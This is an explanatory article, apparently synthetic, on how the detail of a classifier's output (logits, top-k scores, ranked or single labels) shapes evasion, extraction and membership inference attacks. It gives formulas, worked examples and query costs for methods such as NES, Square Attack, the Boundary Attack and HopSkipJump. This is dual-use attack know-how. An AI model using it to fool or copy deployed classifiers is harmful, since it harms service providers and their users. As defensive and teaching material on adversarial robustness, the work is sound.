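# Output granularity in attacks on machine-learning models: full scores, top-k scores and labels only

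## What can a model return, and what does each form of output tell an attacker?

Output granularity is the amount of detail in a machine-learning model's answer to a query. A model that sorts photographs may return a number for every category it has learned, numbers for only the few most likely categories, or just the name of one category. Companies commonly offer such models through an API, an interface that takes an input from a customer's program and sends back the model's output, while the model stays on the company's servers. Attackers can also query the model through the API. The detail in the answers partly determines what attackers can do with them, so researchers classify attacks by the kind of output each one needs.

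Three attacks recur in this literature. Evasion makes a trained model make mistakes on inputs the attacker chooses. The attacker usually changes a correctly classified input so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the result is called an adversarial example. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Extraction copies a model's behavior or its weights by querying it. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the model's training data. Membership itself can be sensitive. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of medical studies of a rare disease, where being in the data reveals a diagnosis.

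### From logits to a label

For each input, a classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers p that sum to one. For class i among K classes, in the standard form that Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, also use:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

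The predicted label is the class with the largest p.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, wolf and fox, and computes the logits 3.2, 2.5 and 0.4 for a photograph. The exponentials are about 24.53, 12.18 and 1.49, which sum to 38.21. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.6421 for dog, 0.3189 for wolf and 0.0390 for fox, and the label is "dog". Converting logits to probabilities loses only their common level, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The differences between logits can still be recovered from the probabilities. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.6421/0.3189 is 0.7, which is 3.2 minus 2.5.

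A score is any number that a service attaches to a class to express confidence. It is usually one of these probabilities, though some services use their own scale. If an attacker alters a few pixels so that the logits move to 3.15, 2.52 and 0.4, the user sees one of the following, depending on the service.

| Form of output | Original photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | dog 3.20, wolf 2.50, fox 0.40 | dog 3.15, wolf 2.52, fox 0.40 |
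| Full vector of scores | dog 0.6421, wolf 0.3189, fox 0.0390 | dog 0.6264, wolf 0.3336, fox 0.0400 |
| Full vector, rounded to one decimal | dog 0.6, wolf 0.3, fox 0.0 | dog 0.6, wolf 0.3, fox 0.0 |
| Top-2 scores | dog 0.6421, wolf 0.3189 | dog 0.6264, wolf 0.3336 |
| Top-1 score | dog 0.6421 | dog 0.6264 |
| Ranked labels | dog, wolf, fox | dog, wolf, fox |
| Single label | dog | dog |

The alteration did not fool the model, but it lowered the score for dog by about 0.016. An attacker who sees exact scores learns from this drop that the alteration was a step in the right direction, and can keep going that way. This is the core of a score-based attack, which needs the model's scores for its queries. If the model returns the rounded vector, the ranked labels or the single label, its answers before and after the alteration are identical, and the attacker learns only that the change was too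 small.

In an extraction attack, the attacker collects the target model's answers and uses them to train a surrogate, a local substitute for the target. The surrogate can learn from the full score vector that this dog looks much like a wolf and little like a fox. From the label alone, the attacker can build only the training vector (1, 0, 0), in which wolf and fox are equally wrong.

Membership inference often starts from the loss, which measures how badly the model did on a record. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the score on the record's true class, which the attacker knows. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. In the photograph example, the loss is 0.44 if the true class is dog and 1.14 if it is wolf. An attacker who sees the full vector can compute the loss in either case. With a top-1 score, the attacker can compute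 it exactly only when the model is right, and with only a label, the attacker learns just whether the model was right.

How much information is lost by truncating the output depends on the number of classes. With three classes and probabilities that sum to one, a top-2 output loses nothing, because the third score is whatever remains. With a thousand classes, a top-5 output leaves 995 scores unknown apart from their sum. Measured roughly in bits, with a thousand classes, a single label carries at most about 10 bits, a ranked list of five labels just under 50, and a full vector of 32-bit numbers up to 32,000. An attacker may not have a use for all those digits, but some do. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, assumed access to logits as 64-bit numbers to recover the weights of a small network directly.

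### Why "black-box" does not settle the question

Security researchers more often sort attackers by what they know. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture (the layout of the network) and its hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge of the system and can at most send it queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights.

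Output granularity matters a great deal to attackers unless they have the weights and can run the model, in which case they can read the logits directly. The term "black-box" does not specify the granularity. NIST describes query access as yielding "labels or model confidences", which covers every row of the table. One black-box attacker may submit a photograph and get a thousand probabilities, while another gets only the label "dog".

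Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) use the term even more broadly in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They include attackers who cannot query the target at all, such as a malware author who has no access to the victim's detector and must prepare the attack on a surrogate, hoping it will also work on the detector. At the other extreme, they include a user who has the model on their own machine inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that keeps the weights encrypted. That user never sees the weights but can send unlimited queries and read every score.

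In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted attacks by the information they use. They objected to the word "oracle", then common for attacks through queries, because it does not convey what that information is.

The looseness has distorted comparisons between attacks. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers with less access, which makes the older ones look weaker than they are. When they gave one of the older attacks surrogate models too, the newer paper's claim of better performance no longer held.

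### How the taxonomies divide the levels

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines black-box access as the ability to submit any input and receive the probabilities of all classes, and then defines three restrictions on that access. In the query-limited setting, the attacker can make only a fixed number of queries because of cost or slow responses. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top k classes, and these scores need not be probabilities. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees only a list of k labels in order of likelihood, or a single label when k = 1.

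Only two of these settings concern output granularity. A query budget limits how many answers the attacker gets, whatever each answer contains, so it can be combined with any row of the table.

Suya and colleagues' taxonomy has four separate dimensions: whether the attacker can query the target interactively, what the API returns, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data. They divide API outputs into "hard-label" (the predicted label alone), "top-K" (scores for some but not all classes) and "complete confidence vector". They stress that a top-1 score gives an attacker more than a label alone, since it includes the model's confidence.

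NIST's March 2025 edition is coarser. It divides black-box evasion into score-based attacks, where the attacker obtains confidence scores or logits, and "decision-based" attacks, where the attacker obtains only the final predicted labels. The term "decision-based" goes back to Brendel and colleagues. For membership inference, NIST calls the same condition a "label-only" threat model.

Jagielski and colleagues, who write about extraction, draw the finest distinctions, with five levels from label to logits. Set side by side, the four schemes look like this:

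| Form of output | Ilyas and colleagues | Jagielski and colleagues | Suya and colleagues | NIST (evasion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | no category | logits | no category | score-based |
| Scores for all classes | black-box | scores | complete confidence vector | score-based |
| Scores for the top k | partial-information | top-k scores | top-K | score-based, not singled out |
| Score for the top class | partial-information, k = 1 | label and score | top-K, k = 1 | score-based, not singled out |
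| Ranked labels | label-only | no category | no category | no category |
| Single label | label-only, k = 1 | label | hard-label | decision-based |

Sources disagree most sharply about how to classify ranked labels. Ilyas and colleagues count them as label-only because they include no scores. Suya and colleagues limit their lowest category to APIs that return only the predicted label, and their middle category requires scores, so a ranked list fits neither. NIST's "final predicted labels" could be read to include a ranked list, but the methods it cites under that heading search along the boundary where the label changes, which suggests one label per query.

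Ranked labels should be treated as a separate level of output because they can show an attacker progress that a single label does not. For example, an attacker who wants a photograph of a dog to be classified as a fox can see "fox" rise from third place to second. A label-only attack in the strict sense needs just the predicted label. Ilyas and colleagues designed their label-only method to exploit a ranked list but tested it with k = 1, so their measured results belong to the strict case.

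None of the four schemes has a category for rounded scores, even though rounding is an obvious thing for a provider to try.

### Services at each level

In 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, Clarifai offered a detector of "not safe for work" images that returned one probability. Because the detector had only two classes, that number was equivalent to the full vector of scores. The price of the service limited how many queries an attacker could afford. After the first 2,500 predictions, it started at $2.40 per thousand, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.

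Google Cloud Vision returned top-k scores in 2018, with at most ten labels per image out of several thousand. The number of labels varied from query to query, and the scores did not sum to one, so an attacker could not subtract them from one to find the total score of the hidden classes. Suya and colleagues still placed it in the top-k category in 2023, alongside Clarifai models that returned scores for at most 200 classes. They explain that services limit their output because sending a score for each of tens of thousands of possible labels would burden the network and be of little use to ordinary users.

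In 2018, Google Photos gave each of a user's pictures an ordered list of labels without scores. Suya and colleagues give a generic example of single-label output, a face-recognition tool that reports match or mismatch.

The sources disagree about which level of output is normal. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that confidence scores are rarely accessible in real applications, with autonomous cars as their leading example. Suya and colleagues think someone attacking a deployed classifier's API is most likely to get top-k scores. Both can be right about the systems they have in mind, because an image-labeling API returns its predictions to customers, whereas a car's classifier feeds a steering system and outsiders see only what the car does. Research has not closely matched either view. Of the 164 attacks in the survey, only the one by Ilyas and colleagues was explicitly designed for top-k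 scores.

### The nesting principle

An attacker can compute the coarser forms of output from a more detailed one. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, keeping only the k highest gives the top-k scores, and removing the numbers leaves ranked labels, the first of which is the single label. An attack that needs only labels therefore also works, with the same number of queries, on a service that returns scores with them, because the attacker can ignore the scores. But an attack that uses the full vector of scores doesn't work on a service that returns only a label, unless the attacker finds another way to supply the missing scores.

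A provider that withholds scores can block the attacks that depend on them, but this does nothing against label-only attacks. The best possible attack on a detailed output is at least as good as the best possible attack on any coarser output derived from it.

However, these forms of output cannot all be ranked from most to least informative. A user cannot work out the second-place class from a top-1 score of 0.6421, or that score from a list that only ranks the classes. Rounding can even hide the label, since scores of 0.52 and 0.48 both become 0.5, and the user cannot tell which class won unless the service also names it.

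The principle also concerns what attacks could achieve, and published attacks may fall short of that. Jagielski and colleagues say only that more access should in general make an adversary more effective. Suya and colleagues found an exception when they adapted a strong score-based attack to top-k output and it did worse than an existing attack that used only labels. The label-only attack would have run unchanged against the top-k service, so the result reflects how little work had gone into top-k attacks and gives a provider no reason to think that returning top-k scores is safer than returning labels.

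## How can an attacker reconstruct a score from labels alone?

An attacker with only labels can make up for the missing score by querying many inputs close to the target input. If a service still labels a photograph "dog" after the attacker has altered it heavily, the model is probably confident. If a slight alteration changes the label to "wolf", the model was nearly undecided. The attacker is measuring the margin, which is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Most label-only attacks depend on some version of this measurement. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, averaged the labels of randomly altered copies of an image and used the result in place of the score.

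### Distance and confidence in a linear model

For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin and the confidence carry the same information. Such a model multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b, which gives the number z = w·x + b. It answers "dog" if z is positive and "wolf" if z is negative. Its confidence in "dog" is

h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

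This is the logistic function. Softmax reduces to it when there are two classes, with z as the difference between their logits.

The boundary is the flat surface on which z = 0, and the shortest route to it from x runs at right angles to it, along the direction of w. Each unit of distance along that route lowers z by ||w||, the length of the weight vector, so z reaches zero after a distance of

d = (w·x + b) / ||w||

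Since ||w|| is the same for every input, a larger margin always means higher confidence. An attacker who knows d and ||w|| can multiply them to get z, then compute the exact confidence from z. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) start from this equivalence and conjecture that it roughly holds for neural networks too, because a network behaves much like a linear function near the data.

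### Measuring the margin

An attacker can find the boundary by binary search. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and queries the point halfway between them. If the midpoint has the same label as the first input, the boundary crosses the line in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The attacker then repeats the process on that half, so each query halves the segment known to contain the boundary. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which attacks models for tabular data, finds the second input by taking larger and larger random steps away from the original record until the label changes. It then searches between the last point with the old label and the first with a new one.

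This gives the distance to the boundary along one line, which equals the margin only if the line follows the shortest route to the boundary. In a linear model with margin d, a line at an angle θ to that route crosses the boundary at a distance of d/cos θ, so a line 60 degrees off gives twice the margin. Random lines overestimate the margin by far more when the input has many features. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that, for a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, the random noise needed to change the label scales as the margin times the square root of the number of features. For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 features, the square root is about 55.

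The attacker therefore has to search along many lines for the shortest distance to the decision boundary, or work out which way the boundary faces. The HopSkipJump attack estimates that direction from the labels of random points around a place where a line crosses the boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that conventional methods need about 20 queries to measure the distance along one line to a precision of 0.001. Its own method saves queries by testing two lines at the same distance. If the label changes on only one, the attacker drops the other without measuring it exactly.

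The second way needs no line at all. The attacker adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) with standard deviation s to every feature, many times over, and counts how often the label survives. In a linear model, only the part of the noise that points along the shortest route can change the label. That part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation s, however many features there are. The label survives if the noise moves the input toward the boundary by less than d, which gives

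P(label survives) = Φ(d/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If p is the observed survival rate, the margin is s·Φ⁻¹(p).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) writes the same relation in terms of the error rate, 1 − p. In its example, a linear model errs on 1% of noisy copies at s = 0.1, so the boundary must be about 0.23 from the original input. With 3,072 features, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. The attacker can therefore measure a small margin using inputs that are far from the closest point of the boundary.

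### A worked example

Suppose a linear model is 0.88 confident that a photograph shows a dog, but returns only the label. A confidence of 0.88 corresponds to a logit z of about 2. If the model's weight vector has norm ||w|| = 4, the photograph's distance from the decision boundary (the margin) is 2/4 = 0.5. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s = 0.5 to the photograph. The boundary is then one standard deviation away, so the label stays the same with probability Φ(1), about 84%.

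With 400 noisy copies, the standard error of the survival rate is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 400), or about 0.018. To convert this into an error on the margin, the attacker multiplies by s and divides by 0.242, the height of the bell curve at one standard deviation. The estimated margin is therefore 0.50, give or take about 0.038. Multiplying by ||w|| gives an error of 0.15 on z, which puts the estimated confidence roughly between 0.86 and 0.90.

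Ten steps of binary search are much more accurate than the noise method if the attacker already has an input labelled "wolf" one unit away on the shortest route. The search narrows the distance to an interval of 1/1,024, so the midpoint is off by at most 0.0005. The noise method would need about 2.3 million queries for a standard error that small, because its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. But this comparison leaves out the queries needed to find the shortest route. On a line 60 degrees off, the search would be just as precise but would give a distance of 1.0, and the attacker would conclude that the confidence was 0.98. Choquette-Choo and colleagues saw this trade-off on neural networks. With fewer than 300 queries, noise worked better than their other label-only methods, while with many queries a search along the boundary gave more precise distances.

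The noise level s also has to suit the margin. At s = 0.05, the boundary in the example would be ten standard deviations away, and all 400 answers would be "dog". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculated in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that establishing a distance of even four standard deviations with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies, all with the same label. An attacker can choose s by trying several values on a surrogate model.

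Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, put the two formulas together to compute a confidence directly from the error rate under noise, μ:

h = 1 / (1 + exp(s · Φ⁻¹(μ) · ||w||))

With μ = 0.16, s = 0.5 and ||w|| = 4, this recovers 0.88. They wanted to reconstruct typical training images, such as the faces a recognition system had learned, which required a score for every class. They split the remainder evenly among the other classes. In a ten-class problem, a computed confidence of 0.82 leaves 0.02 for each of the other nine. For the photograph of the dog, wolf and fox in the previous section, this would give wolf and fox 0.18 each, when their true scores were 0.32 and 0.04. An attacker could do somewhat better by also counting how many noisy copies receive each wrong label. If 60 copies are labelled wolf and three are labelled fox, wolf is very likely the runner-up.

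### Bits per answer

A label that names one of K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or one bit in a two-class problem. A score with four decimals can take about 10,000 values, so it carries up to 13.3 bits. Thirteen two-class labels have only 8,192 possible combinations, so an attacker with labels alone needs at least 14 to determine one such score.

Binary search comes close to this limit because the two answers are equally likely at each step, so every query yields a full bit. The noise method yields far less per query. In the worked example, if the attacker knew at the start only that the margin was between 0 and 1, the 400 answers would supply less than three bits about it in total, because each answer depends mostly on the random noise.

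Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply a standard result from information theory to attacks on language models, and the result holds for classifiers as well. Suppose the attacker has to pick the right one of M equally likely possibilities and may be wrong with probability at most ε. If each answer reveals I bits about the target, the number of queries N must satisfy

N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂ M − 1) / I

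If the boundary has 1,024 possible positions, the error rate is 1% and each answer provides one bit, the lower bound is nine queries, and binary search uses ten. If each answer provides 10 bits, the bound drops to one query. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a shorter formula, log₂(1/ε)/I, which they apply even to targets with only two possible values. The formula cannot be correct in general for such targets, because one noiseless yes-or-no answer is enough to identify the value, whatever ε is.

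In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) derived a bound on the number of queries needed for evasion. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution and the training algorithm, but not the training set, and may ask only yes-or-no questions about labels. The attacker aims to cause at least half the errors that someone with full knowledge of the model could cause. If no fixed plan of attack would work on more than one in a million of the models that training could have produced, the attacker needs about 20 queries to find out which plan to use.

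An attacker needs more queries when the boundary is less predictable. Głuch and Urbanke studied a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. They proved that, on a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples. Each example shapes the boundary only in its own neighborhood, so a query in one place reveals little about the boundary elsewhere. They suspect that linear classifiers and neural networks are much easier to attack.

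These results set a minimum number of queries for an attack but do not rule it out. Hiding scores reduces the information in each answer, but an attacker can compensate with more queries as long as each answer still reveals something. At Clarifai's 2018 price, the 400 queries in the worked example would cost about a dollar. An attack that needed 10,000 scores of that quality would take four million queries and cost $9,600. That price might deter some attackers, but it would not stop anyone with enough money or free queries.

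### Where the method weakens

The formulas are exact only for flat boundaries, and neural networks have curved ones. When the boundary is curved, a line can cross from "dog" to "wolf" and back several times, and binary search finds one of these crossings, which may not be the nearest. The noise method measures how much of the surrounding space has a different label, and a thin sliver of "wolf" close to the photograph hardly affects this measurement.

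For several image classifiers, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified with the distance to the nearest error that a white-box search could find. Most test images fell close to the line that a linear model would give. A model trained to resist adversarial examples deviated most, with larger margins than predicted. Individual images can also be far from the line. For a photograph of a panda, the rate at which noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle" predicted a boundary 0.246 away. The search found an image with that label at 0.189 and one labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

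Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds for any boundary, but it applies to a second classifier, which returns whichever label the original model gives most often to noisy copies of the input. If noisy copies keep that label with a probability p above one half, the second classifier's answer cannot change within a distance of s·Φ⁻¹(p) of the input. The original model's own boundary can be closer. Some newer attacks use the boundary's curvature instead of assuming the boundary is flat. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an earlier method, CGBA, that searches along a semicircle, which is certain to meet the boundary however it curves.

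The attacker also cannot learn the scale of w from the labels. Without it, they can rank inputs by confidence but cannot calculate the confidence itself. Ye and colleagues took ||w|| from a linear model they had trained on similar data. This is a rough substitute, because ||w|| depends on how long a model was trained and with what settings. In a neural network, the equivalent of ||w|| is the local slope, which varies between inputs, so even the ranking can fail. Two photographs may both have a margin of 0.5, but if the local slopes are 4 and 2, the confidences are 0.88 and 0.73.

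Wrong or random labels hurt binary search most, because a single wrong label discards the half of the line that contains the boundary. If 5% of labels are wrong, about 40% of ten-step searches include at least one. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) flipped 5% of the labels of a classifier for handwritten digits, and the typical alteration that HopSkipJump needed grew from 0.006 to 0.022. They replaced binary search with a method that keeps a running estimate of the boundary's position and the noise in the labels, and uses it to choose the most informative next query. Their attack still needed an alteration of only 0.006 with 10% of the labels flipped, though with very noisy models it could need a million queries. Wrong labels affect the count of surviving labels less. In the worked example, 5% wrong labels would lower the survival rate from 84% to 81% and the estimated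 margin from 0.50 to 0.43, and an attacker who knew the error rate could correct for it.

Random labels can even help the attacker. If a service draws its label at random according to the scores, the attacker can send the same photograph 400 times and use the share of "dog" answers to estimate the confidence of 0.88. The standard error is 0.016, so the estimate is about as accurate as the one from 400 noisy copies, and the attacker doesn't need to know ||w||.

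Text and other discrete inputs are harder, because there is no point halfway between two words. For records with yes-or-no features, Choquette-Choo and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with random flips and tuned the flip probability on a surrogate model. For a sentence, an attacker can make an ordered list of word changes and use binary search to find how many to apply before the label changes. But the result is a whole number that depends on the order of the list, and changing even one word may alter the meaning enough to make a different label correct.

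## How does the search for an adversarial example change as the output gets coarser?

An attacker makes an adversarial example by finding a small change to the input that moves it across the decision boundary. With the model's weights, the attacker can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which a class's score changes with each input value, and follow it to the boundary. Without the weights, the attacker has to get this guidance by querying the model. Full scores provide it almost anywhere, because most changes to the input alter the scores slightly. Top-k scores provide it only for the classes on the list. A single label changes only at the boundary, so label-only attacks make most of their queries near it.

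Most of the tests below use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on whether it is targeted and on how much the attacker may alter the input. Researchers measure the alteration by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, or by its ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance the previous section used for the margin. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 lets the attacker shift every value by about 13 of the usual 255 levels. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and shifting all of them by 0.05 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 19.4. Tests with an ℓ2 limit often allow a distance of only 2 or 4, so query counts under the two norms are not comparable.

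### Following the scores

The most direct method imitates the gradient one input value at a time. ZOO, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2017, does this with finite differences. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label the photograph of the dog "fox", which currently has a score of 0.0390. Raising one pixel value by 0.001 gives a fox score of 0.0392, and lowering it by 0.001 gives 0.0388. The score changed by 0.0004 over a distance of 0.002, so the slope for that value is 0.2. In general, for input value i and a small step h,

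slope_i ≈ (F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

where F is the score the attacker wants to change and e_i is an alteration of size one to value i alone.

Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per value. Ilyas and colleagues point out that one complete gradient for a color image of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. ZOO avoids estimating complete gradients by updating the image a few values at a time. It produced targeted adversarial examples for small images, but only untargeted ones for ImageNet.

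Random directions make the estimate much cheaper. Ilyas and colleagues used a method called natural evolution strategies, or NES, which alters all the values at once with Gaussian noise. For n random noise vectors u_1 to u_n and a small noise level σ, the estimated gradient of the score for class y is

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(y | x + σu_i) − P(y | x − σu_i)] · u_i

Each bracket is the difference between the scores of two images, one altered along u_i and one altered in the opposite direction. Dividing it by 2σ gives the slope of the score along u_i. The formula multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results, so the estimate moves toward directions that raise the score for "fox" and away from those that lower it. With enough random directions, the errors average out and the estimate approaches the true gradient.

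The attack estimates each gradient from only 50 queries, sent as 25 pairs, although the image has 268,203 values. In a linear model, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient would be about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so a step along the estimate would gain about 1% of what the same step along the true gradient would. Over many steps, the random errors mostly cancel while the small correct part adds up. The attack can succeed despite so much wasted movement because an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 on an image this size allows an ℓ2 distance of up to about 26.

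After each estimate, the attacker updates the image with

x_new = clip(x + η · sign(g))

Here sign(g) is +1 or −1 for each value, η is the step size (0.01 in these tests), and clip pulls back any value that has moved more than 0.05 from the original photograph. Ilyas and colleagues ran this attack against Inception V3, an image classifier with 78% accuracy, on 1,000 test images, each with a random target class. It succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries, enough for 231 gradient estimates. They estimated that it needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation methods, but did not compare it directly with ZOO, because ZOO minimizes the ℓ2 norm and runs for a fixed number of steps.

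An attacker can also search without gradients. Square Attack picks a random square region of the image, shifts its colors as far as the limit allows, and queries the result. The attacker keeps the change if the score moves the right way and discards it otherwise. Each trial takes one query and can make immediate progress, whereas NES uses 50 queries before it takes a step. Suya and colleagues count Square Attack among the best score-based methods for a fixed limit on the alteration. In their tests, it succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries when used alone. The average fell to 117 when they first tried adversarial examples built on surrogate models and used Square Attack only on the images where those failed.

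Untargeted attacks on ordinary models can be so easy that their success reveals little about the attack method. Square Attack fooled Inception V3 on about 35% of images with its first query, before it had received any feedback, because its random starting pattern was enough.

### Keeping the target class on the list

Truncating the scores to the top k hardly affects untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues note that most untargeted score-based attacks need only the score of the correct class. That class has the highest score until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can run the same algorithm with only the top-1 score.

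A targeted attack is harder. If a service returns the top five classes for a photograph of skiers and "dog" is not among them, no small alteration will produce a score for "dog", so the attacker cannot tell which changes make that label more likely. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by reversing the search. Their partial-information attack starts from a photograph of a dog, which the service already labels "dog", and gradually turns it into the photograph of the skiers while keeping "dog" on the list.

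1. The attacker takes the dog photograph and clips every value to within 0.5 of the corresponding value in the skier photograph.
2. The attacker estimates the gradient of the "dog" score with NES, which is possible because "dog" is on the list.
3. The attacker takes a step that raises the "dog" score and tightens the limit slightly, by 0.001 in their tests.
4. If "dog" drops off the list, the attacker tries a smaller step. If even very small steps fail, the attacker loosens the limit again and tightens it more slowly from then on.
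5. The search ends when every value is within 0.05 of the skier photograph and "dog" is the top label.

Steps 2 and 3 have opposite effects on the "dog" score. Tightening the limit makes the image look more like skiers and lowers the score. Following the gradient raises the score again, so the limit can be tightened further.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the hardest case, k = 1, in which "dog" has to remain the top label throughout the search. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images with a median of 49,624 queries, about 4.3 times as many as with full scores. Many of the extra queries come from tightening the limit gradually. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 rounds even if every reduction succeeds. At 50 queries per gradient, those rounds use 22,500 queries, not counting checks or repeated attempts.

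Suya and colleagues tried to improve on this by adapting Square Attack to the same reversed search. The NES version tightened the limit based on a fixed loss threshold, which did not work with Square Attack, so they used a threshold that halves whenever ten attempts in a row fail. With a top-1 score and up to 100,000 queries per image, the adapted attack clearly beat the NES version as the number of queries grew.

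SignFlip, an attack that needs only labels, then beat this top-k attack over most of the range. It also starts from an image of the target class and keeps that class as the top label. It repeatedly tightens the limit and reverses the direction of the alteration for a few randomly chosen values. By the nesting principle, SignFlip's better results show only that top-k attacks were immature. Suya and colleagues suggest using the score in a label-only attack, though their first experiments indicate that this is not straightforward.

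### Rebuilding the score from labels

When the service returned only labels, Ilyas and colleagues kept the same reversed search but replaced each missing "dog" score with a version of the survival count from the previous section, taken over 50 noisy copies. If the service returns a ranked list, each copy counts for more the higher "dog" appears on its list.

| Attacker sees | Search starts from | Queries per gradient | Images tested | Success | Median queries |
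|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | Original image | 50 | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | Image of the target class | 50 | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label | Image of the target class | 2,500 | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

All three rows are for targeted attacks on Inception V3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The label-only attack needs about 54 times as many queries as the top-1 attack, almost entirely because it uses 50 copies in place of each score. Both attacks take about 1,000 gradient steps. The small drop in success is weak evidence of a real difference, since with 100 images a rate of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points.

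Simulating a score-based attack with labels took 2.7 million queries, but that figure is little evidence of what labels can achieve. When the image is well inside the "dog" region, most of the 50 copies get the same label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. Methods designed for labels avoid those queries by staying close to the boundary.

### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues published the first effective label-only attack on large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original. This can be an image of random pixels in an untargeted attack, and is any image of the target class in a targeted one. The attacker then moves the image toward the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong.

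In each round, the attacker draws a random direction and moves the image sideways, keeping its distance from the original the same. The attacker then moves it slightly closer to the original. If the model still gives the wrong label, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise, the attacker goes back to the old one and draws another direction.

The attacker adjusts the sizes of the sideways steps and the steps toward the original during the search. Close to a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over the length of a step, so the attacker shortens the sideways steps. If too few of the steps toward the original succeed, the attacker shortens those as well. The attack has converged when the steps toward the original have shrunk almost to zero.

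If each successful round brings the image 1% closer to the original and a quarter of the rounds succeed, cutting the distance to a tenth takes 229 successes, or about 900 rounds. But as the image approaches the original, the moves that still succeed get smaller, so later progress takes far more rounds. On ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million predictions per image over 20 images. The white-box attack DeepFool needed seven predictions and 37 gradients for the same task. An attacker who needs only an alteration that people will not notice can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries the image clearly looked like a cat to a person, while the model still labeled it "dalmatian".

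On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, altered images more than a well-tuned white-box attack did. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) tuned Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack for each image and found that it needed an average ℓ2 distance of 1.94, against 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries. Brendel and colleagues had reported that the Boundary Attack's final alterations were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but Cheng, Le and colleagues point out that this comparison ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with a single setting for every image.

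The Boundary Attack does have an advantage over attacks that follow scores or gradients. It uses only labels, so changes to the scores don't affect it unless the labels change too. Defensive distillation, a defense from 2016, trains a network so that its scores saturate at 0 and 1. The gradient then almost vanishes, which cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two distilled networks, the mean squared size of the alteration it needed grew by a factor of 1.2 for handwritten digits and 2.3 for small color photographs.

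HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, replaces the random walk with an estimate of the direction in which the boundary faces. It repeats three moves:

1. A binary search between the current misclassified image and the original finds a point on the boundary.
2. The attacker queries B copies of that point with small random alterations u_1 to u_B, and records φ = +1 for each copy that the model gets wrong and −1 for each that it gets right. The average of φ_b · u_b points away from the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
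3. The attacker takes a large step in that direction, halving it if the label turns out to be right again. The next binary search starts from there.

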